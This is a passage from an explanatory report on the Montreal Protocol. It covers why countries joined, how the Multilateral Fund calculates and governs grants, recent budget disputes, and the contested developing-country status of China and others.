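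The fund matters most for a country that depends little on trade in the restricted goods. Suppose one of the ten can make its own CFCs and, whether it joins or not, loses only 0.4 for each trading partner that makes the opposite choice. Even if all nine others join, it loses 3.6 by staying out, which is less than the 4 it would pay to join, so it stays out. If the fund pays it 3, it joins once six others have. China and India were in roughly this position, which would explain why trade restrictions that worked on importers did not work on them until money was also available.

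According to Policy Exchange's pamphlet, the payments leave a developing country no worse off than if it did not take part, and the threat of trade restrictions makes staying out worse than joining. Barrett thinks the payments also made the threat more legitimate, because the treaty used that threat to enforce terms that developing countries could regard as fair.

He also explains that outsiders had reason to believe the threat because members had their own interest in closing their markets to factories outside the treaty. Trade restrictions usually hurt the country that imposes them, so governments may not follow through. But members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, where factories could undercut theirs and cancel out the environmental gain.

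Linking trade to treaty membership does not always persuade countries to join. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) modelled what happens when outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. In their model, countries still refuse to join if the trade at stake is worth too little compared with the gain from free-riding. If it is worth enough, countries face a coordination problem with a good and a bad outcome, and they may reach either.

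They then tested this with groups in a laboratory. In some groups, a single vote was enough to link trade to the public good. In others, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Under the second rule, fewer groups attempted the link, but those that did were more likely to succeed, and groups did better overall.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same design in the Montreal Protocol, which took effect only after a minimum number of countries had ratified it. The comparison works better for rich countries than for China or India, because rich countries could reach that minimum by themselves. The rule helped them commit together but did nothing to ensure that the large developing countries would follow.

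### What the timing of ratification shows

If Barrett is right, each new member should have made other countries more likely to join. This is hard to test because countries may ratify in quick succession for another reason, such as new scientific findings or the creation of the Fund.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, tried to separate these influences. He modelled governments that decide in every period whether to join, while the net benefit of membership rises over time. In the model, other countries' decisions can speed up or delay a government's entry. Wagner used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate which effect occurred and how strong it was. Barrett and Dannenberg report the result as support for the coordination argument: because of the trade restriction, early adoption by some countries caused others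 to adopt.

This is the best statistical evidence for the argument, but it depends heavily on the model. Each country ratified only once, and substitutes, science, money and trade rules were all changing during the same few years. The model does allow membership to become more attractive over time, so the estimated influence of other members is not simply a general trend toward joining.

The dates of individual accessions cannot separate the Fund from the trade bans:

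| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 June 1990 | The London meeting ends after adopting the Fund |
| 14 June 1991 | China joins |
| 21 June 1991 | Parties adopt the list of products containing CFCs and halons |
| 27 February 1992 | South Korea joins |
| 27 May 1992 | The product list takes effect |
| 19 June 1992 | India joins |
| 1 January 1993 | All members must ban exports of the original chemicals to non-members |

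China joined a week before the parties adopted the product list, and India joined three weeks after the list took effect. Both joined after the parties had promised them money. The list, the money, or both could explain the timing.

South Korea exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, so it is a good case for examining the effect of trade pressure. It joined three months before the product list took effect and accepted the London Amendment on 10 December 1992, according to UNEP. Three weeks later, members had to stop selling the original CFCs and halons to countries outside the treaty.

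But according to an OECD study of South Korea's environmental industry, the government decided to regulate the chemicals in January 1992, although it could have used the ten-year delay, because of evidence that the ozone layer was thinning faster than expected. In 1990, before joining the Protocol, South Korea had also passed a law limiting CFCs. The study does not attribute the country's accession to Article 4.

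It does describe another kind of commercial pressure. By the early 2000s, South Korean manufacturers had switched to HFCs because CFCs made a product unsalable in most export markets. Article 4's ban on products from non-members cannot explain the switch, because South Korea had already joined. Most export markets had given up CFCs, so exporters would have faced this pressure even if their government had never joined.

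### The objection that falling costs drove accession

Critics of the trade explanation argue that countries joined because protecting the ozone layer had become cheap. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* says the Protocol succeeded partly because reasonable substitutes were available and the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states had reason to act even if others did not act. On this account, governments would have joined without the trade bans.

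Barrett accepts much of this. In Policy Exchange's pamphlet he calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable". The damage from ozone loss was large, and the cost of replacing the chemicals was modest. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make and sell their replacements. Barrett still argues that the treaty's design made a large difference.

One reply is that the treaty helped to produce the substitutes and lower their cost. DuPont's decision to resume research in 1986 suggests that companies invested once they expected regulation. DeSombre reports that in 1988, a year after the signing, AT&T and DuPont announced competitively priced alternatives for electronics, food packaging and some other uses.

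Substitutes were also still expensive for many uses, and DeSombre reports that many sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced. The United States narrowed the gap by taxing ozone-depleting chemicals. The base rate rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995 and was multiplied by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. Refrigerator factories in China and India did not pay that tax, so CFCs generally remained cheaper for them when their governments joined.

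DeSombre notes that major developing-country producers increased their consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals during the 1990s, after joining. They would have had little reason to do so if substitutes had already been cheaper. This also suggests that their governments accepted a distant deadline and a promise of payment while the old chemicals still made commercial sense.

The Fund lowered costs for China and India by offering to pay much of the cost of compliance. This supports an explanation based on costs, but it doesn't show that the treaty's incentives were unnecessary, because the Fund was one of them. It also doesn't show how much the trade bans added. Barrett points out that members never had to impose the bans and takes this as a sign that the threat worked, but members wouldn't have had to impose them if countries had joined for other reasons either.

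The best evidence that trade pressure led developing countries to join may be the 26 that had done so by May 1990. They joined before the parties had agreed on a fund, when many substitutes were scarce or expensive, and those that imported their CFCs risked losing their supply if they stayed out. Some may have expected funding or worried about the ozone layer. The Fund is a more convincing explanation for China and India, which could produce their own CFCs.

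## What does the Multilateral Fund pay for, and who controls it?

The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in meeting the Montreal Protocol's limits. These range from new machinery for a refrigerator factory to training for customs officers. Rich countries provide the money, but they hold only half the seats on the committee that spends it.

### What counts as an incremental cost

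Article 10 of the Protocol requires the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties. An incremental cost is the amount a country spends beyond what it would have spent by continuing to use the controlled substance. If a refrigerator needs a compressor that costs $40 instead of $36, the incremental cost is $4. If the new refrigerant is also $1 cheaper per refrigerator, the incremental cost falls to $3.

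The word "agreed" narrows the promise considerably, because the parties keep an indicative list of the kinds of cost that qualify and the Fund's committee decides on each request. The first list, from the early 1990s, included converting equipment, buying patents, retraining workers and retiring plants early, as well as higher operating costs, such as more expensive raw materials.

The list for HFCs is similar, but in a report to the parties, the Multilateral Fund (2025) also includes the cost of introducing flammable or toxic substitutes safely. This matters because some of the refrigerants that warm the climate least, such as propane, catch fire easily.

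The rule that contributions must come on top of other aid is hard to check, because nobody can observe how much aid a donor would have given without the Fund.

### What one factory receives

A hypothetical factory that makes home refrigerators uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year and plans to switch to isobutane, a flammable gas with little warming effect. It needs new filling machines, gas detectors and ventilation, which cost $900,000. Better compressors and other parts add $650,000 to its operating costs over the period the Fund covers, while cheaper refrigerant saves $150,000. The incremental cost is therefore $1.4 million.

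The Fund may not pay all of that, because it limits how much it spends per kilogram of HFC that a factory gives up. For home refrigerators the limit is $13.76, of which up to $5.75 can go on operating costs. The factory's net operating costs come to $5 per kilogram, so they qualify in full. Its total costs come to $14 per kilogram, which is $0.24 over the limit.

The Fund reduces the grant further if owners in rich countries hold part of the company, because it does not pay for their share. In this example, they hold 20 per cent.

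| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment and safety work | $900,000 |
| Extra operating costs, after savings | $500,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,400,000 |
| Most the limit allows (100,000 kg × $13.76) | $1,376,000 |
| Deduction for 20% foreign ownership | $275,200 |
| Grant | $1,100,800 |

The owners must pay the remaining $299,200 themselves. If they want to double the factory's capacity at the same time, they pay for that too, because expansion is not a cost of complying.

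The limits differ by industry, with $16.50 per kilogram for commercial refrigeration and $9 for polyurethane foam. Small companies can receive 32 per cent more in refrigeration and air conditioning, or 40 per cent more in foam, because a gas detector costs much the same whether a factory uses 10 tonnes or 100. A company owned even partly by a multinational does not qualify for these higher limits.

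The Fund also excludes factory capacity that companies installed after 1 January 2020 in most developing countries, or after 1 January 2024 in the ten countries with later HFC deadlines. Without a cut-off, a company could build a line that uses HFCs and then ask the Fund to pay for replacing it, much as China did with halons in 1996. But a cut-off that companies know in advance gives them a reason to build before it. The parties set these dates in their 2016 decision on HFCs, so the Chinese producers who hurried to finish HFC plants in 2019 may have wanted compensation as well as quotas.

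### Chemical plants and repair workshops

Converting a plant that makes HFCs may be impossible or too expensive. The Fund can instead compensate the owners for lost profits, pay workers who lose their jobs and cover the cost of dismantling the plant. The committee will decide these grants case by case.

Many developing countries have no such factories and use HFCs mainly to repair existing equipment. They need trained technicians, recovery machines and customs officers who can recognise illegal imports. According to the Multilateral Fund, a country that used less than 15 tonnes a year for servicing in its baseline years gets $135,000 to meet the first 10 per cent cut. The grant rises in steps to $360,000 for a country that used between 300 and 360 tonnes. Larger users generally get up to $5.10 per kilogram.

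These grants are generous per kilogram but small in total. If a country that uses 30 tonnes must cut 3, its grant of $145,000 is about $48 per kilogram. The country still has to write regulations, run a licensing system and train people with that money. When the parties discussed the next budget in July 2026, Cuba, Samoa and the Cook Islands argued that these fixed costs weigh more heavily on small countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026). The treaty's experts confirmed that their estimates for such countries mainly covered fixed and training costs.

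### Seven seats each

An Executive Committee of 14 governments controls the Fund. Every year the parties choose seven members from the Article 5 (developing-country) parties and seven from the other parties. The chair alternates between the two groups. In 2025 the developing members were Argentina, Bahrain, China, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan, Lesotho and Togo, and the others were Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Sweden and the United States.

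The committee decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. If all 14 members vote, it needs at least ten votes, including at least four from each group. A proposal backed by all seven donors and only three developing countries would therefore fail, despite having ten votes.

Four members of either group can therefore block a decision. This is unusual for an institution that spends donors' money. At the World Bank, for example, countries that contribute more capital have more votes. In London, developing countries had reason to insist on equality, because a committee that donors controlled could have defined "agreed incremental costs" as narrowly as it liked.

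Governments under the Protocol have so far preferred to keep talking rather than vote. In July 2026 they settled a dispute over membership of another committee without a vote, as the head of the Ozone Secretariat had hoped. A vote would have been the first under the treaty.

Consensus takes time, however. In 2016 the parties asked the Executive Committee to draft rules for HFC grants within two years. The committee started work in 2017 but did not reach agreement until December 2024. By then the freeze on HFCs had applied to most developing countries for almost a year, and the committee still had not decided how to calculate the total amount of HFCs each country could claim funding for.

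The committee relies on others to run projects, mainly four international organisations: the UN Development Programme (UNDP), UNEP, the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the World Bank. They help governments prepare requests, pass the money on and report on the results. Donors can also spend part of their contribution through their own aid agencies. The Fund pays the organisations' overheads. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the treaty's group of technical and economic experts, includes these overheads in the estimates in its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026).

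Those experts advise on how much money the Fund needs, but the Meeting of the Parties sets the total. The Executive Committee then divides it up.

### From single factories to whole countries

In its early years, the Fund mostly paid for projects at individual factories. A project could succeed without reducing the country's consumption. If one factory uses a grant to cut its CFC use by 100 tonnes while a competitor in the same country increases its use by 150, national consumption rises by 50 tonnes.

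One remedy was what the Fund calls an umbrella project, in which a government includes all the remaining factories in an industry and agrees not to ask for more money for any of them. The committee still uses this arrangement for very small companies.

The larger change was to pay governments for meeting national limits. In 1999, for example, the committee agreed to pay China $150 million to phase out its CFC production, which had been about 50,000 weighted tonnes in 1997. China would receive $20 million in the first year and $13 million in each of the next ten. In return, it accepted a production limit that fell almost every year until it reached zero in 2010. The government could choose which plants to close first, but it received each instalment only after inspectors had verified its production.

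The price was about $3 for each kilogram of annual production. Under the older approach, the Fund would have had to assess each plant's costs separately, and when one plant closed, another might have taken over its customers. A national limit required the government to prevent that.

Later agreements also include a fixed deduction for each tonne above the limit. For example, if the deduction is $10,000 a tonne, a country that exceeds its limit by 50 tonnes can lose $500,000 of a $2 million instalment. The committee can also withhold the whole instalment until the country is back within its limit.

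The current plans for HFCs work similarly. A government commits itself to at least the 10 per cent cut "without further requests for funding", and it must report progress each time it asks for another instalment. By October 2026 the committee had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million in total, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Paying for results shifts risk from the Fund to the government. If conversions cost more than expected, the country must cover the difference or cut consumption another way. The arrangement also depends on inspectors finding all the production. They can check a licensed plant's records, but those records don't show undeclared plants.

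### If the money falls short

Under paragraphs 5 to 7 of Article 5, as amended in London, a developing country can give notice that it cannot comply because support is inadequate. The non-compliance procedure then cannot be used against it until the next Meeting of the Parties, which can extend this protection.

A country that gives notice in January is therefore safe for about ten months if the parties meet in November. The parties could then find more money or give the country longer to comply, but they could also conclude that the support had been sufficient.

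No developing country is known to have given such a notice, probably in part because the Fund has usually paid. A government with a national agreement has also accepted a sum in return for a limit and promised not to ask for more, so it cannot easily say later that the sum was too small. It would have a much better case if donors stopped paying and the Fund missed an instalment.

The provision may still have influenced donors without anyone using it. If they cut the budget too far, they could receive dozens of notices at once, each with a legal basis in the treaty. The parties reduced the Fund's budget in November 2026, which has made it a more practical question how much this risk matters to donors.

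### How the budget has changed

The parties set a budget for the Fund every three years, a process called replenishment. The first budget was $160 million, and the parties agreed to add up to $80 million if large countries such as China and India joined.

By the late 1990s the Fund was much larger. *International Environment* (1997), testimony by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that the United States was due to pay about $39 million a year from 1997 to 1999, roughly a quarter of all contributions. That implies about $156 million a year from all donors. The committee was also allocating money as fast as it came in. UNEP recorded that by November 1998 the Fund had received a total of $847 million, while approved and nearly approved projects came to $877 million.

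The last three budgets have followed a different pattern:

| Years | Total budget | New contributions | Carried over and other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | $540 million | $475 million | $65 million |
| 2024–26 | $965 million | $525.6 million | $439.4 million |
| 2027–29 | $695 million | $360 million | $335 million |

The first row comes from IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022) and the second from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023). The Ozone Secretariat published the figures for 2027 to 2029 after the parties negotiated into the early hours of 7 November 2026.

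The 2024–26 budget was the largest ever, but $439.4 million of it, nearly half, was not new money. Almost all of that came from the previous three years, including contributions that donors still owed. New contributions rose by only about 11 per cent.

The contributions due from donors to the Multilateral Fund will fall by almost a third for 2027 to 2029, to $120 million a year. That is less than donors were due to pay each year in the late 1990s, even before adjusting for inflation.

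### Why the parties agreed on so much less than the estimate

In May 2026 TEAP estimated that the Fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion for 2027 to 2029. It later lowered the range to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The agreed budget is 57 per cent of the lower figure and 41 per cent of the higher one.

Donors argued that the estimates were too high. In July the United States and Australia said that the last budget had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and New Zealand complained that overestimates led to large carry-overs. According to EIA, the United States had also said repeatedly in 2025 that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of the 2024–26 money.

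TEAP's experts followed the parties' instructions and calculated the necessary cuts from each country's baseline, but Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted estimates based on actual consumption. The difference can be large because HFC baselines are often higher than consumption. For example, a country with a baseline of 12.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent that consumes 10 million would be counted as needing to cut 1.26 million tonnes by 2029, even though it already consumes less than its 2029 limit of 11.34 million.

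The country still needs help. If its demand for cooling grows by 5 per cent a year, its consumption will pass 11.34 million tonnes in the third year. It also has to prepare for much larger cuts later, and replacing equipment takes years. An estimate based on current consumption would leave out both costs.

TEAP also assumed that all 19 developing countries that had not yet ratified the Kigali Amendment would do so, which it admitted was optimistic. But it left out the costs of recovering refrigerant from old equipment and of digital tools for repair technicians, although Bahrain, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Armenia wanted the estimates to include them.

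The unspent money is the donors' best evidence. The parties had told the Executive Committee to commit its whole $965 million budget by the end of 2026. If all of the $335 million carried over comes from that budget, the committee will have used only about 65 per cent of it.

Some of the money probably went unspent because the committee was late, not because countries didn't need it. The committee agreed on the rules for HFC grants only in December 2024, when a third of the budget period had passed. Until then, a factory that wanted to give up HFCs could not know how much the Fund would pay per kilogram. Donors hold half the committee's seats, so they and the developing countries share responsibility for the delay. The pandemic also delayed agreement on the 2021–23 budget until July 2022, halfway through the period, which helps explain why so much was left for the next one.

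Developing countries wanted a budget in line with the experts' figures. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon argued for this in July, and at the November meeting Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, called for "an adequate and predictable replenishment". allAfrica reported that pressure on government budgets also affected the talks.

The Ozone Secretariat described the $695 million replenishment as "continued and adequate support", but many delegates thought it did not reflect developing countries' growing needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

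Whether $695 million is enough depends partly on timing. The parties can postpone some costs, because TEAP could spread the same costs differently across its estimates for the next three budgets. But TEAP already expects needs of $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–32, falling to between $600 million and $700 million afterwards. Costs postponed from 2027–29 would probably add to the 2030–32 budget. In those same years, most developing countries must keep HCFCs near zero, and those in the slower HFC group must make their first HFC cut.

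### Do donors have to pay?

Article 10 says that rich countries' contributions "shall" finance the Fund, which reads like an obligation, and it bases their shares on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. But Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan told the other parties in 2023 that they regarded contributions as voluntary. The same five countries have a slower HFC schedule than other rich countries.

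In the last hours of that year's meeting, Russia asked the parties to delete a paragraph in the draft budget decision that mentioned unpaid contributions from countries moving from planned to market economies. Canada, the United States, the EU and Japan objected but gave way early on Saturday morning, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The deletion allowed the budget to pass but didn't settle the legal question.

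The parties had dealt with late payment before. According to UNEP's list of decisions, they adopted decisions in 1992 and 1993 on the "temporary difficulties" of Hungary, Bulgaria and Poland, and another in 1997 on outstanding contributions. In practice the parties urge donors to pay in full and on time. A developing country that exceeds its limit can lose part of its grant, but a donor that does not pay faces no comparable automatic penalty.

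The United States matters most here, because it has provided about a quarter of the Fund's money since 1991. If its share stayed the same, it would owe about $90 million of the new contributions for 2027 to 2029, or $30 million a year.

It is uncertain whether the United States will pay. *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) reports that President Trump proposed in 2025 to cancel money already set aside for the Protocol, as part of a plan to take back $437 million from international organisations and programmes. House Republicans then published a spending bill for 2026 with no money for the treaty, according to E&E News' *House bill for State Department funding guts climate programs*.

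But the United States has not abandoned the Fund as it has some others. It argued for lower estimates in the July 2026 budget talks. It had left the Green Climate Fund that January with immediate effect, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Announces the United States’ Immediate Withdrawal from the Green Climate Fund* (2026).

Commercial interest may explain the difference. Supporters in Washington told Schonhardt that the Multilateral Fund creates customers for American companies, because countries such as India often buy American air conditioners when they want ones without harmful chemicals. American industry groups also support the treaty. These interests give the US government a reason to stay in the Protocol, but they do not oblige Congress to provide the money each year.

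### Has the Fund spent its money well?

The Fund has been cheap by its own measures. In November 2026 Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, UNEP's deputy head, said the first HFC plans were already helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The $174.5 million approved for those plans works out at a little over $2 a tonne. The full cost is somewhat higher, because governments and companies also paid part of it. UNEP also carries out some of the Fund's projects, so it is not a neutral judge.

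China's CFC agreement is a better test, since the $3 per kilogram bought a verifiable result. Even there, the Fund cannot show how much of the reduction it caused, because China had already accepted a 2010 end date under the treaty. The agreement added yearly production limits until then and gave China a financial reason to keep to them.

Critics also complain that the money moves slowly. A grant has to pass from the committee to an international organisation, then to a government and often to a company. Some of the delay is deliberate, because the fund pays by results and has to wait for them. The eight years the committee spent on its HFC rules are harder to defend, since companies were making investment decisions throughout.

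The most serious criticism is that the Fund paid factories to adopt chemicals that they now have to give up. A refrigerator factory that used a grant in the 1990s to replace CFCs with HFCs can now apply for another grant to replace the HFCs. A foam factory may have switched from CFCs to HCFCs and then to HFCs, so its next conversion will be its third.

The Fund's defenders can point out that HFCs do not damage the ozone layer and that the treaty did not limit them until 2016. Waiting for a chemical with no drawbacks would have kept factories on CFCs for longer. This defence is weaker for home refrigerators, because German shops were selling models that used hydrocarbons as early as 1993, and hydrocarbons would not have needed replacing.

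The committee has decided to pay for some factories to convert again. Under its 2024 rules, a factory that moved to HFCs while giving up CFCs or HCFCs can receive a grant on the same terms as one that has never had any support. So can a factory that used its own money to switch from HCFCs to strongly warming HFCs before 2025. A factory that takes a grant now for a less harmful HFC, because nothing better is available, can apply again later if its country needs a further conversion to make its final cut.

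Refusing another grant would have punished companies for following the advice of the time and left their governments to meet the HFC limits without help. But paying for every conversion weakens the incentive to choose the most durable substitute first. A company that expects the Fund to pay again has less reason to spend a little more on a refrigerant that will still be legal in twenty years.

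## Which countries count as developing, and how does a country leave the group?

To qualify for the Montreal Protocol's later deadlines, a country must be a developing country and consume little of the original CFCs and halons. Anyone with the data can apply the consumption test, but the treaty does not define "developing country", and its members never agreed on a definition. They drew up a list instead. Only five countries have left it, all at their own request.

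### A list instead of a formula

At their first meeting, in May 1989, the parties named the countries that would count as developing. The list in Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) includes Bahrain, the Bahamas and Brunei as well as Bangladesh and Benin. It also includes China, which had not yet joined the treaty.

In 1991 Turkey asked to be added to the list of developing countries. The parties agreed, noting that the World Bank, the OECD and UNDP all classed Turkey as developing. According to UNEP's *Decision III/5*, they also asked a working group to "study and fully define the criteria" for future applicants. The group recommended setting no criteria and considering each application individually as it arrived. The parties noted this advice in 1992, as UNEP's *Decision IV/7* records.

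The parties gave no reason in either decision for not setting a threshold for new applicants. One likely reason is that a threshold would have raised questions about countries already on the list, such as Brunei. The parties ended up with a procedure for adding countries but none for removing a country that wanted to stay.

### Countries that consumed too much

A country could be on the list of developing countries and still fail the consumption test. For a country of one million people, the limit of 0.3 kilograms per person came to 300 tonnes a year. If it consumed 400 tonnes in 1992, it was not an Article 5 party and had to follow the rich countries' schedule. If it cut its consumption to 290 tonnes by 1998, it could then qualify.

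Article 5 does not specify whether a country already in the group that exceeds the limit leaves the group or stays in it but has broken a rule. The parties discussed such countries in 1992. In November 1993 they classified some developing countries as outside Article 5 and readmitted others they had previously excluded, as the title of InforMEA's *Decision V/4* (1993) shows.

Some governments did not know how much of the ozone-depleting substances their countries consumed. UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, from 1994, allowed the treaty's secretariat to classify a country provisionally when its data were incomplete, but provisional Article 5 status lasted only two years. A government that never established its figures therefore risked losing the extra time to comply.

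Brunei was on the 1989 list of developing countries, yet in 1997 it had to ask the parties to reclassify it as an Article 5 party. Either high consumption or missing data seems to have kept it out until then. By 2014, a US regulation reproduced by FindLaw listed Brunei as an Article 5 party.

The consumption test, which measured chemicals rather than wealth, is the closest the Protocol has come to automatic graduation. It no longer works because only new members have been able to qualify through it since 1999, and developing countries' limits on CFCs and halons fell to zero in 2010. No equivalent test exists for HFCs, so a country cannot lose its status by consuming too many of them.

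### Who joined the group and who left

The table shows the changes that individual countries requested, from the index of decisions in UNEP's *Definitions and classification*.

| Year | Country | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Turkey | Entered | III/5 |
| 1996 | Georgia | Entered | VIII/29 |
| 1997 | Moldova | Entered | IX/26 |
| 1997 | South Africa | Entered | IX/27 |
| 1997 | Brunei | Asked for Article 5 status | IX/33 |
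| 2000 | Kyrgyzstan | Entered | XII/11 |
| 2000 | Slovenia | Left | XII/12 |
| 2002 | Armenia | Entered | XIV/2 |
| 2004 | Turkmenistan | Entered | XVI/39 |
| 2004 | Malta | Left | XVI/40 |
| 2005 | Cyprus | Left | XVII/2 |
| 2007 | Romania | Left | XIX/19 |
| 2013 | Croatia | Left | XXV/16 |

Five of the entrants had been part of the Soviet Union, which was not on the developing list. When Kyrgyzstan applied, the parties considered its difficult economic situation, its low consumption and the World Bank's view that it was a developing country (UNEP, *Decision XII/11*). For South Africa, they noted that UNDP and the OECD classed it as developing, as did other environmental treaties (UNEP, *Decision IX/27*). The parties have therefore used other organisations' classifications when deciding whether to admit a country, but have never used them to remove one.

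South Africa's case also shows that developing-country status and eligibility for funding can be decided separately. The parties accepted South Africa as a developing country in 1997, but in 2007 they took another decision on whether it was eligible for help from the Multilateral Fund.

All five countries that left the group have joined the European Union. Slovenia, Malta and Cyprus became members in May 2004, Romania in January 2007 and Croatia in July 2013. Slovenia asked to leave the group more than three years before it joined the EU, while it was a candidate. Malta, Romania and Croatia left the group in the year they joined the EU, and Cyprus left the year after.

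Every Article 5 party that joined the EU left the group, and no country has left it for any other reason. EU law on these chemicals applies to every member state and was generally stricter than the Protocol, so a new member could not have made much use of the Protocol's delay for developing countries. This explains the departures better than rising incomes do. Chile and Singapore also became much richer, but they had no similar union to join and stayed in the group.

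### Rich countries that stayed

The six Arab Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) are all Article 5 parties in the group with the latest HFC deadlines. Kuwait held one of the seven developing-country seats on the Fund's Executive Committee in 2024, according to IISD's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023).

Some of these countries keep the later deadlines but do not take the money. In an email exchange between EU governments (Wilmart, *Montreal Protocol*, 2023), French officials wrote that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had agreed not to request funding, without any formal decision by the parties. Both countries kept the developing countries' timetable and did not have to contribute to the Fund. German officials added that China and others already went without some of the support they could claim. These accounts come from other governments,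 and because the arrangements are informal, a country could presumably change its mind.

The same officials disagreed about Singapore. Germany listed it among the countries that still had Article 5 status, while Finland thought that Singapore and South Korea had both voluntarily given up that status. UNEP's index contains no request from either country to leave the group, so the German account fits the record better, and South Korea has probably kept its status too.

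Mismatches also occur in the other direction. Swedish officials pointed out that Azerbaijan contributes to the Fund even though the OECD lists it as eligible for aid. In July 2026 Azerbaijan proposed that it follow the slower HFC schedule that applies to Russia and four other non-Article 5 parties. The parties put the proposal on the agenda for November, according to UNEP's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

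### The American case against China's status

In September 2022, shortly before approving ratification of the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27, the US Senate voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country. The condition, proposed by Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, required the State Department to seek a change in China's status. Sullivan argued that China had the world's second-largest economy and would receive much of the money America gave to help implement the treaty, according to Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China’s developing country status*.

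In April 2022 John Thompson, a State Department official, told senators that he did not think developing-country status gave China a real competitive advantage, because American-made substitutes would soon make HFCs obsolete. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group that opposed ratification, replied that China would not defend the status so firmly if it were worth nothing. But China may have been defending it for the sake of other treaties. Finnish officials noted that China also refuses to discuss its status under the UN climate convention, where much more money is at stake.

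The United States put its proposal on the agenda for the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023. Swedish officials understood it to mean that China would take on all of a rich country's obligations on 1 January 2025, with no transition. China's required cut in HCFCs would have risen from 67.5 per cent to 100 per cent, and its HFC freeze would have become a 40 per cent cut. Because that cut is measured from the baseline, China's HFC limit would have been about 29 per cent below its 2023 consumption.

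In Nairobi, the American delegate said that the proposal was not political and simply reflected how much China had changed since 1989. According to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023), the delegate's reasons were that China had become the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals and had world-leading companies in the industries that use them. Japan raised fairness to donors, saying that the funding system should reflect changes in countries' economic standing, according to IISD's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023). Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda, but on procedural grounds.

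### The objections

China wanted the item removed from the agenda. Its delegate argued that countries had always requested changes to their own status and that letting one country reclassify another would violate state sovereignty. Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau agreed. The Gambia called the proposal "trivial politicking", and another delegate warned that many other developing countries would be next.

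The record mostly supports China on self-nomination. No country had ever lost its place on the developing list at another country's request. The United States was right that the parties had reclassified countries before, most clearly in 1993, but those changes seem to have been based on the treaty's consumption test, which China still passed. The 1992 decision to consider applications individually doesn't support the American case much either, because it concerns countries that want to enter the group.

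China also argued that its status rested on historical responsibility, since rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. As in 1987, this argument bears more on who should pay than on deadlines, and it is weaker for HFCs, which China now consumes more of than any other country. China's delegate said that a few economic indicators could not determine whether the country was still developing, and that a large gap with developed countries remained.

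The most awkward objection for the United States was that its proposal covered only China. German officials noted that Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had all come off the OECD's list of aid recipients, yet the proposal left them out. The OECD removes a country from that list once its income per person has stayed above a threshold for three years. French officials put China's income at $12,850 per person in 2023, about 7 per cent below the threshold of $13,845. An income formula would therefore have removed Saudi Arabia and Singapore from the developing-country group and left China in it.

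European governments sympathized more with the complaint than with the proposal. The Czech Republic offered to co-sponsor the proposal. Sweden thought China should no longer count as developing but doubted the proposal's technical grounds. Germany preferred to abstain, fearing that a fight could endanger the whole HFC phase-down just before developing countries' first limit took effect. Finland worried that a fight could endanger China's cooperation against illegal production.

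Several of these governments wanted China to stop receiving money but were reluctant to change its deadlines. Poland thought that other countries should lose their HFC funding along with China, but that all of them should keep the schedules agreed in Kigali. Finland also suggested that a reclassified country could keep its Kigali dates, and France thought that China might copy the Saudi arrangement.

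### How the dispute ended

The parties never decided whether China is a developing country. They adopted the agenda with the American item in square brackets, pending informal talks, and did not return to the item in plenary. IISD reported that most participants expected not to discuss it again "for a long time".

So far they have been right. In December 2023, Congress broadened the instruction to seek China's reclassification so that it also covered other treaties. A separate Senate bill would have withheld American contributions to the Fund until China lost its developing-country status. But the United States does not appear to have renewed its proposal at the parties' meetings in 2024 or 2025, and UNEP's note on the agenda for November 2026 does not mention it.

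The State of Palestine wants the parties to recognise it as an Article 5 party so that it can receive help from the Fund. In 2024 the parties postponed the question for a year, according to IISD's *Summary report, 27 October* (2024). Palestine presented a draft decision in July 2025, which received considerable support but no consensus. Some parties had questions about its ratification of the treaty's amendments and about the consumption data that Article 5 requires.

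Palestine itself asked for another postponement that November, while the United States and Israel repeated their general reservations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The question was on the agenda again for November 2026. Palestine had applied on its own behalf, as China's defenders said a country should, and still had to wait. The practice of deciding by consensus protects countries already on the list, but it also lets a few objectors delay a new applicant.

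### Convergence by date, not by graduation

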